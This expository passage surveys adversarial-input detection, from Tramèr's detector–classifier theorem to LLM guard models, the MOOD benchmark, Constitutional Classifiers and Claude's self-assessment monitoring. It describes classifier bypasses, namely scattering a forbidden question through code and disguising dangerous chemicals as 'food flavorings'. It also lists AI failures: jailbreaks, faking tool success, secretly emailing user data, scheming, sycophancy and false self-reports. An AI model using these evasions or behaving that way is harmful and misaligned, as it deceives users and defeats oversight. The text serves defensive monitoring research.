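The classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.
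3. If there is no such input, choose a label at random.

To prove the theorem, take any normal input x on which the detector is robust. The detector labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Now suppose an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂. The triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then gives:

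d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of x, where every input the detector accepts gets the correct label. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x. It can fail only for x on which the detector was not robust, which make up a share β of normal inputs. On unaltered inputs, it copies every label the detector gives, so its risk is no higher than α.

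For example, suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness 100, and ε is 8. An attacker changes the brightness to 104, and the detector rejects the changed image. The classifier searches brightnesses from 100 to 108 and finds that the detector accepts 107. Since 107 is within 8 of 100, its label must be correct.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

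Step 2 makes the classifier impractically slow. Searching all the images near a given image for one that a neural network accepts is an intractable problem.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects an input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. Suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε away, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of x̂ must then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier gives the correct label, so the detector cannot have accepted x̂. This detector is also slow, and it rejects normal inputs on which the classifier is not robust.

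### Using the theorem to check claims

Suppose a new detector for CIFAR-10 is claimed to have 90% robust accuracy with detection at an L∞ distance of 8/255, where robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk. If the claim is true, then by the theorem the detector yields a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance. The new classifier's error rate would be 10%, less than half the best known rate of about 21%.

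Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Most papers reported separate error rates, so he combined them into a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on normal inputs)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4, and had an error rate of 5% on normal images. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% at a distance of 2.

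For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

The check does not prove a result wrong, because a slow classifier might be easier to make robust than a fast one. If so, a detector could imply a surprisingly good slow classifier without being suspicious. Tramèr doubts this but does not rule it out. Existing training methods already make classifiers fully robust on CIFAR-10's training images, so a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robustness, and the slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector did.

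Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites had a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%, respectively.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out a fast, robust detector, because the classifier it implies may be too slow to use. A detector may also protect against changes twice as large as those a classifier of the same robustness can handle, which is an advantage if the operator can tolerate rejecting inputs.

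The theorem also applies only when the attacker must stay within a set distance of the original input. An attacker may instead place a small but conspicuous patch in a scene. The size of a patch does not obey the triangle inequality. If one patch alters the top left corner of an image and another alters the bottom right, no small patch covers both changes. Tramèr left this case open. The theorem also has limited relevance to jailbreak prompts, which can differ completely from any harmless text.

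*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects adversarial patches by comparing a classifier's predictions on masked copies of an image. For each image it can certify, the method guarantees detection of every harmful patched version. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attackers with full knowledge of a defence could substantially bypass most of the existing ones that lack such guarantees. Defences that used complex or random models, or that relied on properties all effective patches share, were harder to bypass.

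Finally, the theorem concerns the worst case, where an input counts as a failure if even one harmful alteration exists within ε, however hard it is to find. A real attacker may know little about the detector and have only a few tries. Xu and colleagues point out that an operator who notices failed attempts can identify the client responsible and block it before an attack succeeds.

Suppose a detector flags 40% of altered images and 5% of normal ones, each independently. An attacker who sends ten altered images has a 99% chance of causing at least one alarm, but an ordinary user who sends ten normal images still has a 40% chance. The operator would do better to count each user's alarms than to act on the first one, since the attacker causes four on average and the ordinary user causes 0.5.

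### Detectors tested by informed attackers

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors with full knowledge of how each one worked. Their own detector is a second classifier, called a verifier, which starts as a copy of the primary model. They train it to recover the correct label from images altered to fool both models. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the primary model's answer.

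The experiments compared the verifier with three out-of-distribution (OOD) scores reused as attack detectors, and with a simple classifier that reads the primary model's activations. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (photographs in ten categories) and SVHN (house numbers). Attacks could change an input by at most 8/255 in the L∞ norm or 3 in the L2 norm. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each method detected at a false positive rate of 5%.

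| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, L∞ | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Energy, L∞ | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance, L∞ | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Classifier on activations, L∞ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Verifier, L∞ | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier, L2 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The OOD scores did worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.03, so altered images almost always scored as more normal than unaltered ones. The verifier did much better against L∞ attacks, including two kinds it had not been trained on, but it still missed more than half of them.

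Its advantage came almost entirely from training on attacks aimed at the verifier itself. Without that training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. It had trained only on L∞ attacks, and it missed nearly all L2 attacks on two of the three datasets, possibly because an L2 distance of 3 allows an average change of about 14/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, well above the 8/255 used in training. STL-10's full-size images have nine times as many values, so the same distance allows only about 5/255.

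These results pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the verifier's own thresholds gave a false positive rate of 5.6% and missed 57.2% of L∞ attacks, and the primary model had an error rate of 7.0%. These rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of about 30%, far below what robust classifiers had already achieved at half the distance. Even 30% may be too high, because each attack targeted a wrong category chosen in advance, and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer has more options.

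### Certified detectors

A certified detector comes with a proof that it rejects every successful attack within a stated distance, however the attacker produced it. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its proof on the margin, the gap between a classifier's highest category score and the next highest.

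Some networks have a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance δ changes the list of scores by at most Lδ. If an attacker moves x to x̂ and the predicted category changes, the scores of the old and new categories must have swapped order. The change in the gap between them is at least the sum of the two margins, and it can be at most √2 × Lδ for L2 distances. So:

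margin of x̂ ≤ √2 × Lδ − margin of x

The operator does not know the original input x, but the margin of x cannot be negative. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of up to √2 × Lε therefore catches every successful attack within ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, this threshold is about 0.42.

The rule also rejects every normal input with a margin that small. The table gives false positive rates on CIFAR-10 for this rule and for two earlier certified methods used as detectors, SortNet and CRM. SortNet is a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and CRM is a training method that keeps the constant low. All three detected 100% of attacks.

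| L2 distance | New rule on SortNet | SortNet's own rule | CRM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The improvement over SortNet's own rule is puzzling. That rule rejects an input if the distance within which its label provably cannot change is less than ε. The two rules should reject the same inputs, according to the formula Zhang and colleagues give for this distance. The difference may come from the constants each method uses.

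The protected distances are also very small. An L2 distance of 0.3 on a CIFAR-10 image amounts to changing every value by about 1.4/255. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the image by about 1.7, well beyond the last row of the table. At a false positive rate of 31.5%, the imagined hospital would reject about 3,150 normal X-rays a day.

Most ordinary classifiers have no useful known value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value from how quickly the margin changes near each input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, their two detectors caught every attack in the main tests, with false positive rates of about 15% at a distance of 0.05, 30% at 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. The proof covered only the attacks for which the estimate of L was high enough, between 62% and 83% of them. Checking whether the estimate is high enough requires the original image, so an operator cannot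 tell whether the proof covers a particular live input.

The tests also included attackers who knew about the detectors and tried to make the margin as large as possible. None of these attacks got past the detectors on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. The attackers did not target the estimate of L, so these attacks did not test the full decision rule.

At a distance of 0.5, training the classifier to resist attacks cut one detector's false positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the detection rate stayed at 99% or higher. This fits Tramèr's argument that detection and robust classification improve together.

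Certified detectors can also use the extra-category design. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) uses several reject categories, because one may not cover every possible alteration of an image. The method counts an input as verified if the network classifies it correctly or puts it in any reject category.

### What a credible claim must report

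Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly, check that the attacks stay within their limits and report how often they succeed. If an attack seldom fools even the unprotected primary model, a low number of missed attacks is no evidence that the detector works. Together with the threat model that Serban and colleagues ask for and the combined error rate that Tramèr recommends, this gives a fairly short list of what to report:

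- what the attacker wants, knows about the primary model and the sentinel, and may change, including the distance limit and the number of tries
- how often the attacks fool the primary model alone, and how often they also get past the sentinel when they target both
- results for kinds of attack and distance that were absent from the sentinel's training data
- the false positive rate on normal inputs, and the detection rate at the same threshold
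- robust accuracy with detection, next to that of the best known classifier at half the distance
- for a certified detector, the protected distance and the share of attacks that the proof covers, separately from those it merely caught in tests

The false positive rate is essential even for a certified detector, because a sentinel that rejects every input also catches every attack.

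## Guarding a language model

A chest X-ray model is meant to read only chest X-rays, so a picture of anything else is almost certainly a mistake. But people ask a chatbot for recipes, tax advice, computer code and poems, in many languages, and some of their requests are unlike any that came before. An unusual conversation is therefore only weak evidence of trouble, and harmful conversations can look ordinary.

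For this reason, companies mostly screen conversations with guard models, which learn from labelled examples of known harms. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how Anthropic prompts or fine-tunes versions of its Claude models to detect specific kinds of policy violation, and can run several of these classifiers at once during a conversation. Guard models often read the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages.

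A guard model estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe, while an anomaly detector measures how much it differs from the reference data. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out that a chatbot needs protection against all potentially harmful content, even if it is completely new, and that a reliable monitor also needs a low false positive rate. A guard model may miss new harms, and an anomaly detector may raise too many false alarms.

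### The MOOD benchmark

Existing guard models are hard to test on new harms because they have already trained on vast safety datasets. If researchers found a failure missing from that data, developers would probably add it to the next version. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on a deliberately restricted dataset. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

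The main training set has 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection of requests to AI assistants. A language model wrote replies with a chosen level of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each reply was. The researchers kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them only for testing:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, for example by putting a harmful question in code
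- missing tools, where the assistant pretends to have a software tool that it lacks, or reports success after a tool returned an error
- hidden tool use, where the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone
- insecure code, where the assistant writes a program with a security hole
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being caught
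- extreme sycophancy, where the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully
- controlling replies, which subtly push the user into harmful behaviour.

The first four involve prompts unlike those in the training data, while the last three involve ordinary prompts with unusual replies.

To check that the failures were absent from the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it. The model usually reported matches in less than 1% of conversations, and the researchers attribute most of these to its mistakes. Controlling replies had the highest match rate, at 7.8%. The guard model also detected this failure best, so it may have been less new than the others.

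### Joining a guard model to an anomaly detector

The researchers built their guard models from two families of language model, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, each in three sizes. They set every threshold so that it flagged 1%, or about 22, of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. They then added two anomaly scores.

The first was perplexity. The researchers trained a language model to predict safe conversations one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The perplexity of a conversation with T tokens is:

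perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens) ]

A conversation that the model predicts badly gets a high perplexity.

The second was the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, measured in the guard model's activations at the last token. Training the guard to separate safe from unsafe conversations raised the average detection rate to 44.8%, from 40.0% at best with the original Gemma model's activations.

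The two kinds of score have very different scales, so Feng and colleagues join them with a weighted sum:

S_combined = S_guard + λ S_anomaly

Suppose λ is 0.05. A conversation with a guard score of 1 and a Mahalanobis distance of 100 gets a combined score of 6, and so does one with a guard score of 3.5 and a distance of 50. A stranger conversation therefore triggers an alarm with less evidence of harm. To include both anomaly scores, the researchers first put them on a common scale and average them.

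They choose the largest λ that does not reduce the detection rate on familiar harms at a 1% false positive rate. This gives the anomaly score as much influence as that limit allows, and the choice uses no examples of the seven new failures.

### What the anomaly scores added

The table gives the detection rates for the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
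|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
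| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar harms. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, the guard caught an average of 31.3% by itself and 39.2% with both detectors. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks, but the combination still missed nearly all the failures involving tools or insecure code.

Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of their five scores. They hoped the scores would vary on unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one would be high. But the scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard. Its average was 37.1%, slightly worse than one guard alone.

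Adding anomaly scores from both detectors raised the smallest Qwen guard, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 36.7%, about as high as the 36.0% that the 32-billion-parameter guard reached alone. Five of the six models gained between 5 and 8 percentage points, but the largest Gemma model gained only 0.4. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model was badly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size.

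The benefit was also smaller at a stricter threshold. Both detectors together raised the nine-billion-parameter guard's average from 44.1% to 50.2% at a false positive rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 35.5% at 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 5,000 false alarms, so it might need a threshold at which the detectors add very little.

More varied training data may also help. When the researchers trained the guard on six of the seven failures and tested it on the remaining one, its detection rate rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% for hidden tool use, but only from 0.0% to 1.9% for insecure code.

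Some of the improvement could have come from similarities between the failures. To check, Feng and colleagues trained separate guards on one extra failure each, and counted a conversation as detected if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. On most failures, the single guard with varied training did about as well as the six together, so they conclude that variety alone is not a reliable solution. But the comparison probably understates the value of variety, because the six guards together can flag up to 6% of normal conversations, while the single guard flags 1%.

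### How averaging hides a short anomaly

Perplexity worked well on sycophancy because flattering words appear throughout a sycophantic reply. It failed when only a few tokens were unusual, because their effect almost disappears in the average.

Mild flattery throughout a conversation can raise perplexity much more than one very improbable sentence. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, and −log p averages 2 for normal text, which gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. If the assistant tells a ten-token lie in which each token scores 6, the average over the 500 tokens rises only to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8.0. If the assistant instead flatters the user throughout, so that half the tokens score 3, the average rises to 2.5 and the perplexity to 12.2.

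The words of a lie may even be probable. In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a workout playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Assistants often write that sentence after a tool has worked, and it is wrong here only because of the preceding error message.

An operator could average over short stretches of text and keep the highest result, so that a long conversation would not dilute a short anomaly. But a long conversation would then have more chances to cause a false alarm, and the operator would have to account for this when setting the threshold.

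The Mahalanobis score fails for a different reason. In the largest Qwen guard, the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe conversations towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The score helped most with failures whose activations lay far from this line, and less with sycophantic and controlling replies because their activations lay close to it. The guard's features may leave out differences that it did not need during training, as with the image classifiers that could not separate dogs from cats.

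### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure how often the detectors flag harmless but unfamiliar conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the threshold that flagged 1% of the familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
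| Guard with both | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis version flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili but only 1.8% of the conversations containing insecure code.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data removed most of the false alarms and left the average detection rate at 44.8%. The Mahalanobis formula may explain why so few examples were enough. If a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 across 40,000 English conversations, but a value of 5 in Swahili, a Swahili conversation is 500 standard deviations from the mean. Adding 20 such conversations raises the standard deviation to about 0.11 and cuts the distance to about 45, just below the study's typical range of 50 to 100.

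The same change would make harmful Swahili conversations look more normal too. MOOD contains none, so it can't be used to measure how many the monitor would catch. The guard flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili translations, but it should have flagged about five if it had scored them as it scored the originals. It may therefore give lower scores in Swahili generally, and so miss harms that it would catch in English.

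These errors matter most to speakers of less common languages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that AI adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Reference data drawn from real traffic is therefore likely to contain few conversations in many of the languages spoken there. If the sentinel can block replies, speakers of those languages could lose most of the service.

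The operator might not notice. Suppose 1,000 of a million harmless daily conversations are in Swahili. If the sentinel flags 98.4% of these and 1% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is 1.1%, hardly above the target. The operator would see the problem only by measuring the rate for each language separately.

Even after the correction, Swahili speakers would get false alarms at more than seven times the target rate. The correction also requires someone who can read the flagged conversations and confirm they are harmless, and the operator would need to repeat this for other languages and perhaps for dialects. The 20 added examples were presumably machine translations like the test conversations, so the correction might work less well on text that Swahili speakers write themselves.

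### False refusals and cost in laboratories' classifiers

A guard model that blocks answers refuses a harmless request each time it produces a false positive. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described Constitutional Classifiers, a system that protected a language model with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The system required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

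In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways around that design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the prompt classifier saw only harmless fragments. The attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless when read without the prompt.

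The new classifier therefore reads each reply together with its prompt. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and two in the new system in 226,000. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses less of it in front of the original one. This first classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the original. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be low.

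The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations that the primary model has already produced while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over a short sliding window of tokens. This prevents a whole exchange from being flagged because of one odd token, without averaging over the entire conversation. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. Their errors seem to differ more than those of MOOD's five similar guards, and the combination can do better than either alone.

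The final system used one fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that read prompts and replies together. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of these may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result does not extend to other harms.

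### Stricter classifiers on Claude Fable 5

A classifier that flags few requests on average can still flag many from one group of users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with broader classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's description of them as "separate AI systems". When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

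At launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In a small outside test by seconds0, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions (36%), including every question in high-school biology and 73% of those in virology. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. These results apply to one point in June, and Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

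Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). For Fable 5.1, released in September, the company reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code (Kelly, *Claude Fable 5.1*).

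Neither reduction measures the false positive rate. A classifier that intervenes less often may be stopping fewer harmless requests or letting more harmful ones through. An outsider would need the detection rate before and after each change to tell which.

A classifier also protects only the traffic that reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

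### When the primary model assesses itself

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs no second model. A short instruction after each of Claude's replies prompts Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user does not see this exchange.

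The method needs little extra computation because it reuses the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the text the model has already processed. A separate guard must process the whole conversation again, but Claude only needs to read the new instruction and write a few tokens. The extra computation is under 2%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

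Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of its alarms would be real. The detection rates measure agreement with a stronger model that Anthropic prompted to classify the same conversations, so they leave out any harm that both models missed. Claude learned to write its assessments from examples generated by a similar stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

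凤凰网 also reports that, across four model sizes, the detection rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. In another test, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. Detection of these harms hardly fell, staying above 80% for fraud.

That is far better than the MOOD guards did on most new failures, but the test was probably easier. Claude had presumably learned elsewhere in its training that fraud is harmful, whereas Feng and colleagues tried to keep each new failure out of all their guards' safety training.

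凤凰网 reports that Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block replies, because it worked poorly in tests. Live blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, since attackers learned from each block that they needed to try something else.

The system keeps the flags secret. Each night, it groups them by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team.

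Self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It has also flagged cases in which Claude took actions the user had not authorised.

### What a separate model adds

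O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment gives up an important protection. If an attacker's prompt has persuaded Claude to help, Claude still sees that prompt when it assesses the conversation, and may be persuaded that nothing was wrong. A small separate guard understands less of the context, but the attacker has to fool both it and Claude.

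The flagged cases of unauthorised actions show that Claude sometimes reports its own misconduct, but not how often it fails to do so. A model that had learned to deceive users could also write a false assessment. Even an honest model may miss a mistake caused by a gap in its knowledge, because the assessment relies on the same knowledge as the reply.

Using one model for both jobs also makes changes over time harder to interpret. When Anthropic replaces Claude with a new version, it replaces the monitor too. If the number of flags then rises, users may be behaving worse, or the new version may be better at detecting misuse. An operator with a separate guard can keep that guard unchanged while the primary model changes.

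O'Shei expects operators to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot override. Anthropic already uses self-assessment as an extra layer alongside its separate classifiers, and has used the findings to improve those classifiers.

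## Testing the sentinel, with evidence from hospitals

The same detector can work well with one primary model and badly with another, so the builder has to test a sentinel together with the model it will guard. A reasonable test has five steps:

1. Collect examples of many kinds of shift, such as blurred images, a new scanner or older patients. Use some kinds to build the sentinel and keep the others entirely for the test.
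2. Choose an acceptable false positive rate, set the threshold on clean data alone, and leave it there.
3. Check the false positive rate on clean data that played no part in setting the threshold.
4. Run the sentinel and the primary model on the held-out kinds of shift. Record the detection rate, the delay before an alarm and the share of the primary model's errors that the sentinel catches.
5. Run the sentinel silently on live data, logging its alarms without showing them to anyone who might act on them.

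Splitting the images at random is not enough, because the next fault may be of a kind that is not among them. If a builder has 1,000 blurred X-rays and uses half of them to choose the settings, good results on the other half show only that the sentinel can detect blur.

Confirming that a sentinel has a low false positive rate takes a lot of clean data. A sentinel that tests batches, for example, must process about 300 clean batches without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

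The delay has two parts, according to *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026): the time needed to collect a full batch and the time needed to run the test. The paper measures only the computing time, because the rest depends on how fast data arrives. But collecting the batch can take far longer. If a sentinel tests separate batches of w images and detects the shift in a share r of them, the average delay is roughly:

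delay in days = w / (r × images per day)

With batches of 500 and a detection rate of 50%, the sentinel needs about 1,000 images. The imagined hospital collects that many in under three hours, but a clinic that takes 50 X-rays a week would need 20 weeks.

### Holding out whole kinds of change

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered 2,000 chest X-rays in ten ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness, each at three strengths. They gave the images to two public classifiers and tested batches of 200 at a 5% significance level. A sentinel that monitored the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one that monitored their raw category scores did so in 52%.

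The feature-based sentinel's higher figure does not mean that it detects harm better. In another experiment, the researchers changed the features only in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores, so the classifier's outputs stayed the same. The feature-based sentinel raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the score-based one in none.

They then tested whether each measure of drift could predict the harm from an unfamiliar kind of change. They defined harm as a rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1). For each measure, they fitted a simple formula on nine kinds of change with one classifier and tested it on the tenth kind with the other classifier.

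The best measure was the change in the average predicted probabilities. Its predictions were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm across the other nine kinds. The feature-based measures did not reliably beat that guess. But when the researchers defined harm as a loss of AUROC, a feature-based measure gave the best predictions. A builder therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before using this test to choose a sentinel.

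On clean images, each sentinel raised one or two false alarms in 30 batches, depending on the classifier. That is consistent with the 5% target, but 30 batches are too few to confirm it. With two alarms, the true rate could be from 1% to 22%. Badea and colleagues also used both classifiers even though neither reached the minimum AUROC of 0.75 they had set in advance. Two other networks that passed that minimum showed the same contrast between features and scores when only the ignored directions changed.

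### Catching errors in liver scans

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six detectors on a model that outlines the liver on CT scans and was already in use at a cancer centre in Houston. Medical readers counted an outline as a failure if it would need correcting on at least 10% of the scan's liver images before use.

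The internal test set had 400 patients and the external one had 100, scanned at 69 sites in seven countries. The model failed on 13 internal scans and five external ones.

| Detector | Internal failures caught, of 13 | Internal false positive rate | External failures caught, of 5 | External false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7 | 20% | 2 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 | 15% | 0 | 40% |
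| Softmax with temperature scaling | 2 | 4% | 1 | 17% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 | 37% | 5 | 46% |
| Overlap of outlines | 11 | 23% | 5 | 24% |
| Agreement of surfaces | 13 | 12% | 5 | 23% |

The last three detectors use the five networks that make up the liver model, each trained on a different part of the data. The best detector compares the five outlines in pairs and measures how much of their surfaces lies within 2 mm of each other. If the networks place the liver's edge differently, the model's outline is probably wrong. Plain softmax confidence did much worse, although Jaeger and colleagues found it hard to beat for image classifiers.

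Eighteen failures are too few to establish that the best detector catches every failure. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the detection rate because its method resamples the observed failures, all of which the detector caught. An exact 95% interval extends down to 75% for 13 failures caught out of 13, and down to 48% for five out of five.

Bennett and colleagues set the thresholds on another 400 scans, including 52 failures, rather than on clean data. They chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. This rule does not let the operator control false alarms. The best detector wrongly flagged 12% of good internal scans, so only about 22% of its alarms were real.

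The rule also requires known failures. The researchers acknowledge that finding these by hand is impractical at scale, and that operators may have to repeat the search whenever the model changes. Setting the threshold on clean scans would avoid this search, but those scans would still have to come from the sites where the sentinel will run, because the best detector's false positive rate almost doubled on scans from outside hospitals.

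### When the hospital cannot see inside the model

Comparing the five liver networks requires access to the model. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) instead used 2,919 scans to test a sentinel for commercial products that return only an answer. They trained five networks to detect bleeding in head CT scans, then counted how many agreed with the commercial model.

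| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |
| All five agreed | 1,479 | 138 |

Raising an alarm at any disagreement would catch 454 of the 592 errors, or 77%, but would also flag 36% of the correct answers. All five networks repeated the commercial model's mistake on the other 138 scans. Most of these showed either very faint bleeding or something that looked much like it, so adding similar networks might not help.

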